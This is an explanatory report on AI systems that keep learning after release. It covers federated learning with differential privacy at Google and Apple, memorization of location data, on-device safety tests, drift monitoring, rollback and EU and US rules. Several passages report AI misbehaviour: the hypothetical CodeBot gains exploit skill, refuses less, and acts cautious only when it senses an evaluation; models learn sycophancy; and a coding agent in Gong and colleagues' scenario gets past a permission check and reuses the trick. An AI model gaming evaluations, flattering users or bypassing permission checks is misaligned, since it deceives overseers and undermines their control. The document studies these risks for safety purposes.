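The Spanish model had a ρ of 0.81, which gives an ε of about 9.4 when δ is one in ten billion. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports values of ρ from 0.2 to 2 for more than twenty models, or about 4.5 to 15.6 in ε. Google considers an ε of 10 reasonable and 1 strong, as Xu explains in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*. The published budgets are therefore around "reasonable", and some are weaker.

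As with ε, the guarantee is much weaker for a bystander whom several users mention. Because ρ grows with the square of the number of those users, five users typing about Paul would raise his ρ from 0.81 to about 20.

Only two of the twenty-odd models in the 2023 paper also used secure aggregation. For the others, users had to trust Google's server with individual updates. By July 2025, all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data had differential privacy guarantees, and Google had replaced the older federated models that lacked them (Xu and Zhang, 2025, *Synthetic and federated*), but the system still relied on a trusted server.

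Xu and Zhang also describe a way to reduce the need for private data. Google has a large language model write imitation phone conversations and trains the keyboard model on those first. This made next-word accuracy 22.8% higher, in relative terms, than starting from ordinary web text. Training on real users' data afterwards still improved the model significantly, so the imitation text doesn't fully replace private data.

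On 2 October 2026 Google announced a system that moves the computation back to the server. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Google Research promises faster training, better accuracy, coverage of more devices and privacy guarantees that outsiders can verify. The system uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. This presumably requires data to leave the phone in encrypted form, so a buyer can no longer tell from the word "federated" where the training happens. The protection depends on the hardware, and Gascón and Raykova acknowledge that researchers regularly find new ways to extract information from such environments.

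### Apple's noisy polls

Apple says it doesn't train its foundation models on people's private data or interactions, but it does learn from them in aggregate. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how Apple finds popular requests for Genmoji, its custom emoji. Apple checks whether a certain phrase has appeared on phones whose owners have opted in to sharing analytics, and the phones sometimes send a random response.

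In a simplified version, each phone reports truthfully half the time whether it has seen a phrase, and otherwise reports yes or no at random. A phone that has seen the phrase reports yes 75% of the time, and one that hasn't reports yes 25% of the time, so a single yes is weak evidence that the phone has seen it. But if 10% of 100,000 phones have seen "dinosaur in a cowboy hat", about 30,000 will report yes, compared with about 25,000 if none had. If only Marta's phone has seen a phrase about Paul's dialysis, the expected count rises by just 0.5. Apple sets the noise in its system so that it can discover a term only after hundreds of people have used it.

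Emails are too long for this method. Apple instead writes artificial messages, converts each into a list of numbers that captures its topic and style, and sends the lists to some of the phones. Each phone compares them with a few recent emails and reports, again with noise, which artificial message came closest. Apple uses the messages chosen most often to create training or test data. The recent emails presumably include some from people who never opted in, but the text of these emails stays on the phone.

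Apple's account gives no ε, so outsiders can't compare its protection with Google's. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023), which describes Apple's design for private federated learning, notes that keeping data on devices may not be enough to protect privacy, because gradients carry information about individuals.

### What devices adapt locally

Neither company's system gives each user a personal model. A phone that helps train Gboard sends an update and later receives the same shared model as everyone else. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) lists other Google features trained this way, such as "Hey Google" detection and suggested replies in Messages. These features also use one shared model for all users.

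Learning that happens entirely on the device is mostly narrow. Phone keyboards add words that their owners type often, and face unlock updates its stored measurements as the owner's appearance changes. There is little public evidence of phones, glasses or home assistants training a personal language model on the device. Glasses are especially poorly suited to this because their batteries are small.

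Assistants' memory is moving toward servers. Two features of Google's Pixel 10 phone, Magic Cue (which offers suggestions based on personal data) and the Recorder app, already use Private AI Compute, a sealed environment in Google's cloud, according to TechInformed. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a lasting memory in that environment that would be available across a user's devices. A memory stored only on a phone can't offer that. But builders and buyers can no longer assume that a "private" assistant keeps its memory on the user's device.

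### Memorized movements

Location history is an obvious candidate for learning on the device, because a few days of it can reveal someone's home, workplace and clinic. The August 2026 audit *Secrets Everywhere* measured how much location history seven prediction models memorize, using three public datasets from Shanghai, Shenzhen and a Japanese city. After filtering, the datasets had between 6,132 and 99,610 users each. The models learned from 2,000 three-day trajectories at a time, with a location for every half hour, and predicted where a person would go next.

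For each training trajectory, the researchers collected at least 100 unseen ones with a similar pattern of movement in different places. A model that had learned only general habits should assign the training trajectory and the unseen ones about the same probability. By chance, 10% of the training trajectories would rank in the most probable tenth of their comparison group. For a simple neural network, the share was 21.8% in Shanghai, 67% in Shenzhen and 88.9% in the Japanese city.

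People with regular routines were generally the most exposed, which could include someone who visits the same clinic three times a week. Using a small model did not prevent this either. In Shenzhen, the model with the smallest internal representations memorized the most and predicted the worst. In a simulated attack on the Shanghai data, the researchers gave the model the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a trajectory and had it fill in the rest. It tended to take fewer attempts on trajectories it had memorized more strongly, though the pattern varied between datasets.

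The percentages probably overstate what the models learned about individuals. With only 2,000 training trajectories and, in the Japanese data, about 30,000 possible locations, many comparison trajectories must have passed through places that rarely or never appeared in the training data. A model could rank the real trajectory higher just because its locations had appeared there more often.

The audit also found that the score for a planted, random trajectory didn't consistently match how well the models remembered real ones. Random journeys are very unlike the routines a model is meant to learn. An invented weekly trip therefore has to resemble a real person's habits, and the tester should compare it with other realistic trips.

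These were shared models, trained centrally on many people's movements, so the results don't measure what a personal model on one phone would retain. A personal model is meant to predict its owner's routine, and the danger is that someone else could query it. *Secrets Everywhere* cites earlier work that reconstructed parts of people's trajectories from personalized predictors.

### Privacy from the company or oversight by the company

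The case for local learning is that a company can't read, sell, leak or train on data it never receives. A burglar who steals Marta's speaker gets one household's secrets, while an intruder on a central server may get those of millions of households. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) says federated learning reduces privacy risks because the raw data stays at its source. Local learning also makes some promises easier to believe, since nobody has to trust a contractor not to watch the footage.

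But Paul may worry less about the company than about people who know him. Marta's speaker can learn about his dialysis without sending anything to a server, and her teenage son or another guest can then ask it why Paul is never free on Tuesdays. Encryption protects the data on a stolen phone while it is locked, but it doesn't stop a speaker from answering anyone in the room. Local learning may even leave Paul with nobody to complain to, because the company holds no data about him and the household exemption may cover Marta.

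Developers have a different objection. If each speaker adapts on its own, a million homes can have a million different models, none of which the company has tested. Gascón and Raykova give examples of problems that developers can't see from outside, such as a translation model that fails on new regional slang, or suggested replies so socially awkward that people ignore them. A personal adapter could learn to flatter a lonely user or to guess guests' illnesses without the company knowing. With central training, the company could find the fault, trace it to particular data and correct it for everyone.

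The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of learning. Facts about a household help only that household, so there is little reason to upload them, and the owner can read and correct a text memory on the device more easily than an adapter. General skills, such as understanding how people propose dates, improve with data from many users. To teach those, the company can use federated learning with differential privacy if it has many thousands of devices, or central training on recordings from paid volunteers if it doesn't. Central training on ordinary customers' conversations allows the best oversight, but bystanders bear much of the risk.

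### Testing on the device

A company can recover some oversight by sending its tests to the device instead of bringing the data to the tests. For Marta's speaker this could work as follows:

1. With each software update, the company sends a set of conversations about invented people. Some offer clues to an illness, some ask for a guest's secret, and some invite flattery.
2. While idle, the speaker runs them twice, once on the original model and once with its current adapter and memory.
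3. It fails a test if the adapted version does worse by more than a set margin.
4. After a failure, it switches the adapter off and tells Marta.
5. It reports only "pass" or "fail" to the company, with some random answers mixed in.

The noise is necessary because even one word can reveal private information. For example, a smart speaker that fails the test on kidney disease may have learned from someone who has the disease.

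With the coin-toss scheme from the Apple example, about 26% of reports would be "fail" if the true failure rate were 2%, and 27.5% if it were 5%. Among 100,000 speakers, chance typically moves the reported figure by about 0.14 percentage points, so the company would notice the change. Among 1,000 speakers, chance moves it by about 1.4 points, and the company could easily miss the change. Secure aggregation allows less noise because the server sees only the total.

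A passed test rules out only the problems that someone thought to test for, and a failed one doesn't reveal the cause. The company could try to reproduce the fault in test homes with invented residents, which is slower than reading Marta's logs but exposes nobody's data. The speaker can also search its own memory for real guests' health details and delete them, which the company can't do without uploading the data.

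Google already collects richer reports than pass or fail. Its SafetyCore team, which builds on-device protection against unwanted content on Android phones, is adopting the new aggregation method to measure how often its classifiers are right without seeing what triggered them. For recorded speech, Google's 2026 slides for a USENIX conference show a language model sorting transcripts into categories such as "reminder" or "business meeting" without the analyst or the system's operator being able to see the transcripts. The privacy budget for discovering categories is an ε of 1 per user, much stricter than for most of the keyboard models. The system releases only noisy counts and withholds rare categories, which protects people with unusual conversations but also hides faults that affect only a few homes.

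## Monitoring a system that keeps changing, and reversing what it learned

An assistant that passes every test in June may fail some of them by December because of what it has learned since. Fazl Barez describes such a case, using an invented coding assistant called CodeBot, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an article for the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, has limited skill at exploiting known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

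Within six months, these findings could stop being true in three ways:

- CodeBot works with security researchers who have good reasons to discuss vulnerabilities, and it gets better at exploiting them.
- Programmers object when CodeBot refuses a request, and most of them turn out to have legitimate purposes. If training rewards satisfied users, CodeBot gradually refuses less.
- CodeBot starts to behave more cautiously when questions sound like a formal evaluation, so later tests no longer describe how it treats ordinary users.

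None of this requires an attacker. CodeBot is only a scenario, so it can't show how often such changes happen. The second change has the most experimental support, since training on user ratings has already taught models to please people in harmful ways. In January 2026, Barez thought large-scale continual learning in frontier models was still a long way off, but two months later Cursor described its five-hour training cycle.

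Barez leaves stored memory out of the argument because it is easier to repair than weights. But changes to either can make release test results out of date. The coding agent that became much less likely to refuse harmful requests had changed only by storing strategies from its own work.

### Forecasting where an assistant is heading

A company can retest one shared model after every update, but it can't easily do this for a million personal assistants that change every day. Testing each one for ten minutes a day would keep about 7,000 machines busy around the clock.

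Pacchiardi and colleagues propose letting copies of the system learn in practice environments, which they call trajectory elicitation sandboxes. For Marta's assistant, a sandbox could work like this:

1. The company starts 200 copies in invented households.
2. Each copy goes through months of conversations. Evaluators can write these in advance, have simulated users react to what the assistant says, or let the assistant choose its own next task.
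3. After each round, the copy receives the kind of feedback the product would get and updates its memory or weights.
4. At regular intervals, the company switches learning off, tests the copy's capabilities and propensities, and switches learning back on.

The pauses keep the copy from learning from the tests, which might otherwise teach it to pass tests rather than behave well.

The results show how often ordinary use leads to bad behaviour, and how easily an attacker could push a well-behaved copy into it. They also provide training data for a predictive monitor. Each training example contains a copy's state, the conversations that followed and its next test results, and the monitor learns to predict the test results from the state and conversations. Once the product is in use, the monitor might give Marta's assistant a 30% chance of becoming seriously flattering within ten sessions, and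 the company could pause its learning before that happens. The forecasts need to be calibrated, so that about 30% of the assistants with this forecast do become seriously flattering within ten sessions if they keep learning.

Pacchiardi and colleagues haven't built such a monitor. They cite a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates in its context window, but predicting those shifts is a much easier problem. They also describe two obstacles that could stop the plan from working.

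One is that tiny differences may grow. Two assistants with nearly identical memories could drift apart exponentially, as in chaotic systems such as the weather:

δₜ ≈ δ₀ · e^(λt)

Here δ₀ is the initial difference, δₜ the difference after *t* sessions, and λ the rate of growth. If the difference doubles every session, it grows about a thousandfold in ten sessions. Measuring the assistant's starting state ten times more precisely would then extend a useful forecast by only 3.3 sessions.

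The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, or attractors, and a sample may miss some of them. An assistant might save a note that its user likes reassurance, offer more of it, get thanked and save another similar note. If this loop takes hold in one household in 5,000, a sample of 200 sandbox copies has only about a 4% chance of including a case. A trial can also be too short. A 50-round trial would have missed the sudden deterioration that Shao and colleagues saw in their customer-service agent after round 60.

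Nobody knows how serious either obstacle is for current products. A single pair of diverging copies can reveal the first problem, and a single bad end state can reveal the second, but no number of well-behaved copies can rule out either one.

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore advise developers to build systems whose learning is easier to predict. Developers can choose update rules that shrink differences between copies. If each session leaves 80% of a difference, about 11% remains after ten sessions. They can also cap how much experience a system accumulates, and add circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable. Choosing the system's goals involves a trade-off, because a system that seeks novelty is harder to predict, while one that avoids surprises may get stuck in a bad end state. These measures would all be voluntary, and a product that learns less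 may be less useful.

Output filters are cheap and already in use, and they work regardless of how a model came to produce a harmful answer. Some people therefore think that existing monitoring tools like these are enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues would keep filters, but expect them to miss new capabilities and propensities or to catch them too late. They give no experiment to support this, but their argument is convincing for habits that show up only across many conversations, because a single needless question or compliment, unlike malware, is not worth blocking.

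Barez hopes to look inside the model instead. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produce refusals, they could check those features after every update and perhaps see damage before behaviour changed. But current methods mostly describe models that stay fixed, so builders can't yet rely on this.

### A schedule with limits set in advance

Until forecasting works, a company has to rely on regular tests. The example schedule below is for a product with one shared model and a million personal instances.

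| When | What the company tests | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each shared checkpoint ships | A fixed battery covering refusals, flattery, inferences about invented guests, planted secrets and activity rates | Refusals of harmful requests fall more than 2 points below the original release | The checkpoint doesn't ship |
| Every week | 300 random personal instances and 100 heavily used ones | One confirmed serious failure | Learning stops in similar instances |
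| Every month | New questions on the same subjects as the battery | Results more than 5 points worse than on the battery | The company replaces the battery and retests |
| Every three months | Sandbox copies with more experience than any real user's assistant | Any serious failure | The company caps experience below that level |

The fixed battery lets the company compare versions. The new questions check whether the model has merely adapted to the battery, as CodeBot might.

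Developers should compare each checkpoint with the original release as well as with its predecessor. If a product ships four checkpoints a day and each scores 0.1 points lower than the last, every comparison with the previous version looks harmless, but after a month and 120 checkpoints the total loss is 12 points. Barez suggests a similar rule, called a drift bound, under which a system that moves too far from its tested state has to be evaluated again.

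The battery also has to be large enough that chance alone rarely pushes a result past its limit. Suppose the model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the battery contains 1,000 of them. If the company runs both versions afresh each time, chance alone typically moves the difference between their refusal rates by about 1 percentage point. With 120 checkpoints a month, a 2-point limit would then cause two or three false alarms a month, and staff might start ignoring them. With 4,000 requests, chance would almost never cause a false alarm.

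One named person, with a backup for absences, should be able to stop the system from learning at any hour without the product team's agreement. The decision to stop is easier to defend if the limits that would trigger it are set beforehand. OpenAI had no such limit for sycophancy when it released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

### What a sample of 300 can rule out

If a share *p* of the million instances would fail the test, the probability that 300 randomly chosen ones all pass is

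(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in a sample of 300 is about 5%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. So even when nothing in the sample fails, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), which is 10,000 instances in a million. When no failures are found, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 1,000 instances in a million takes about 3,000 tests, and lowering it to 100 takes about 30,000.

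The calculation assumes that the test always detects a failing instance. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 2%. Ten weeks without a detected failure can't simply be treated as one sample of 3,000, because the instances tested in the first week have since changed.

Choosing some instances deliberately helps when failures are concentrated. If half the assistants used by the most dependent 2% of users have gone wrong, the overall failure rate is 1%. A random sample of 300 assistants would include about three failures on average and has a 5% chance of including none, while a sample of 30 from that group would include about 15. But the company needs a measure of dependence to select the group, and collecting one could intrude on users' privacy. Hours of use and the number of learning updates are cruder measures, but they reveal less about users.

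All of this requires exact test results, which a company can get from assistants that run on its own servers, such as Muse. The company would need a much larger sample from speakers that add random answers to their reports.

### Freezing, rolling back and retraining

When a result crosses a limit, the company should respond in this order:

1. Freeze learning everywhere it could spread the fault, including weight updates, memory writes and lessons shared between users. The assistant can keep answering with learning switched off, unless the fault is dangerous enough to take it offline.
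2. Find out when the fault began by running the test that exposed it on older checkpoints. If the fault has persisted since it first appeared, testing the middle checkpoint and then halving the remaining range finds the start among 120 checkpoints in about seven tests.
3. Roll back to the last checkpoint without the fault, and restore memory from the same date if memory is involved. A checkpoint that merely passed its original tests isn't good enough, since those tests may have missed the fault.
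4. Delete or quarantine whatever the faulty version produced, such as replies saved for training, scores, summaries, skills and shared lessons.
5. Correct the cause, retrain from the clean checkpoint on the remaining data, and run the full battery and the new test before learning resumes.

Rolling back also discards useful learning from the same period, so users may find that the assistant has forgotten things they taught it. Frequent checkpoints reduce this loss. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so 120 checkpoints need about 1.9 terabytes, which most companies can afford.

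Old checkpoints, however, create a privacy problem. If the company trained on Paul's remark in March and deletes it in June, any checkpoint saved between those dates may still contain it, and a later rollback could bring it back. The company should record which data went into each checkpoint and delete checkpoints that it can no longer lawfully use. Unlearning is only a temporary measure while the company retrains the model.

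### When the lesson has already been copied

A rollback removes a habit from one model but leaves any copies elsewhere. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit, mentioning goblins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had traced much of the problem to the optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for this personality tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

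The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions. Training had made the model mention creatures more often, and OpenAI had then used some of the model's answers as examples for further training. In March 2026 the company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its training examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. So OpenAI added an instruction to avoid the habit to the model's instructions for Codex, the company's coding agent.

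Restoring an older model wouldn't have cleaned those training examples. Filtering out the words "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed the raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons that the investigation also found. A harmful habit could be harder to find, because few harmful habits involve such distinctive words.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious hypothetical case. A coding agent gets past a permission check, receives a high score and saves the trick as a reusable skill. The skill is reused in other tasks, and a later model trains on records of that work. Deleting the original session at that point leaves both the skill and the model unchanged.

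To undo this, the company needs a record of what each checkpoint, dataset, skill and shared lesson came from. If version 12 of Marta's assistant started telling callers why guests had cancelled, the company could use the record to find which later versions trained on that version's replies. The company also needs tests, because two versions can share a fault simply because they trained on the same flawed data. Gong and colleagues warn that similar failures alone don't prove that one system passed the fault to another. The record is useful only inside the company. If a customer has exported a faulty skill or another developer has trained on the assistant's replies, the company can do little more than warn them.

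### Updates that leave the released file unchanged

Rolling back is simplest when an update never alters the original model. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make such updates to models stored at low precision. A 4-bit file stores each weight as one of 16 codes, with a scale shared by a block of weights. If the available values are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, for example, everything between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to the code for 0.30. Training can move a weight starting at 0.30 to 0.33, and rounding it again returns the original code.

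The method adds a limited change to each stored weight:

*W* = *Ŵ* + *M* · tanh(*s* · *BA*ᵀ)

*Ŵ* is the stored value, and *M* is the distance to the nearer edge of the rounding interval, less a small safety margin. *B* and *A* are the thin grids of an adapter, and *s* is a fixed number. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, training cannot push a weight out of its interval. The company ships *A* and *B* as a separate file, which is 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes for the largest models, and deleting that file restores the release exactly.

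The proof holds as long as the scales stay fixed and the computer stores the new weights precisely enough. In the largest test, all 24 billion weights covered by the method returned their original codes. In each of two long sequences of updates, one weight in 1.4 billion moved outside its interval, which the researchers attribute to numerical effects at the edge. On published models, the confined updates stored 83% to 99% of a set of real facts.

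The proof covers the released file, but users interact with the updated model. Liu and colleagues say the original safety and accuracy tests don't carry over to the updated model, and one of their experiments shows why. They took an update whose training had gone badly wrong and moved every weight back inside its interval. The file's codes were intact, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about 2.1 million, compared with roughly 11 to 29 for the working model. A model that can break this badly without a change to any code could also become more flattering or remember Paul's dialysis.

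An ordinary adapter kept in a separate file also leaves the released model unchanged, so the better argument for the new method is that the limits it places on changes may reduce damage. In all 16 comparisons where training had worked and the researchers had both measurements, confining an ordinary adapter's changes to the intervals reduced the harm to the model's predictions on other text.

Each update reduces the room for further updates. In the smaller models, each one left about 78% to 85% of the remaining room. At 80%, only about a quarter of the original room is left after six updates. The model can then stop learning even though the file still passes every check. To restore the room, the company has to round the weights again and issue a new file. Rounding again changed between 1.1% and 34.6% of the codes and lowered scores on general tests by an average of 0.8 points.

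Even with these renewals, a model with 8 billion weights learned 76% of the first set of facts but only 38% of the sixth. Its scores fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points on three general tests and by 13.7 on a fourth. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the cycle can continue indefinitely, and they haven't shown how to run the updated model as efficiently as the original 4-bit one. For now, the method lets a company reverse updates exactly and gives it a clear baseline, both of which are useful for step 3 of the response above. The method doesn't address copies, and the company still has to test every update.

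### Rules for systems that change after approval

The EU's AI Act applies its main duties to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants and certain safety components of medical devices. Marta's dinner planner would not normally count as high-risk, but a recruitment tool that learned the same way would.

If a high-risk AI system keeps learning after release, Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires its provider to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The provider must also address any such feedback loops with suitable safeguards. A recruitment tool that learns only from people it recommended is an obvious example, because it gets no data on how the applicants it wrongly rejected would have performed.

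After a substantial modification, a provider must also put a high-risk system through a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) exempts learned changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes. A provider could plausibly meet this condition with a plan to retrain each month on the same kind of applications, for the same purpose and within stated error limits. Unintended learning is harder to fit under the exemption because, by definition, the developer didn't specify it. If it could affect the system's compliance, it is safest to assume the exemption doesn't cover it.

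Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but left both rules unchanged. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) doesn't amend Article 15, and it replaces only paragraph 3 of Article 43. It postpones the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally don't have to meet these rules until their design changes significantly. The regulation's explanation of this grace period doesn't specify whether learned changes count as design changes.

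Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after release. The European Commission's text of *Recital 155* calls this monitoring key to addressing risks from continued learning promptly. The amendment replaces the planned compulsory monitoring template with a voluntary one, which the Commission must include in guidance due by 2 September 2027. Technical standards are also late. By October 2026, only one of the standards requested for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

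The United States has a more detailed process for medical devices. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. For AI software, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but usually needs one for a significant change outside the plan.

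Software that helps Paul's clinic set his dialysis schedule might have a plan to retrain every three months on new patients and release an update only if it misses no more complications than the approved version. This is close to a release gate with limits set in advance. Such a plan works best for a device with a narrow purpose and measurable errors, and would be much harder to write for a general assistant. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work on medical devices by Vokinger and others, who call for standardized tests while a device learns and monitoring after approval.

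The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's SB 53 also uses a training compute threshold. Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that such figures become less reliable if a model gains capabilities through use, because they reflect the model as it was before its users changed it.

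A similar problem affects companies that build on someone else's model. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an article by the law firm Orrick, describes a test under which such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its changes take a third of the original training compute. Training takes roughly 6 calculations per weight per token, so a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ calculations, a third of which is 2.4 × 10²³. If Marta's assistant trained on 100,000 tokens a day, it would reach that threshold in about 137,000 years. A company that pooled that much data from each of a million homes to train one shared model would reach it in 50 days. But a few thousand well-chosen examples can change how a model treats its users, so compute is a poor guide to whether its behaviour needs to be checked again.

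Compute thresholds still have a practical advantage because regulators can apply them before a model is released and without testing every copy. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose keeping rules for models and adding rules for the systems, companies and cloud services around them. They expect monitoring after release to help with continual learning, though much depends on how developers implement it.

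It is also unclear who should be responsible for what a system learns. Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent whose ordinary use gradually teaches a tool to discriminate illegally. The agent caused the change unintentionally, the software company adapted the tool for insurers, and the model's developer knows most about preventing such faults. Regulators could examine individual instances of the tool, but monitoring each one continuously would threaten users' privacy. They could instead regulate how developers allow their models to change, which would give responsibility to the company best able to test and stop the learning process.
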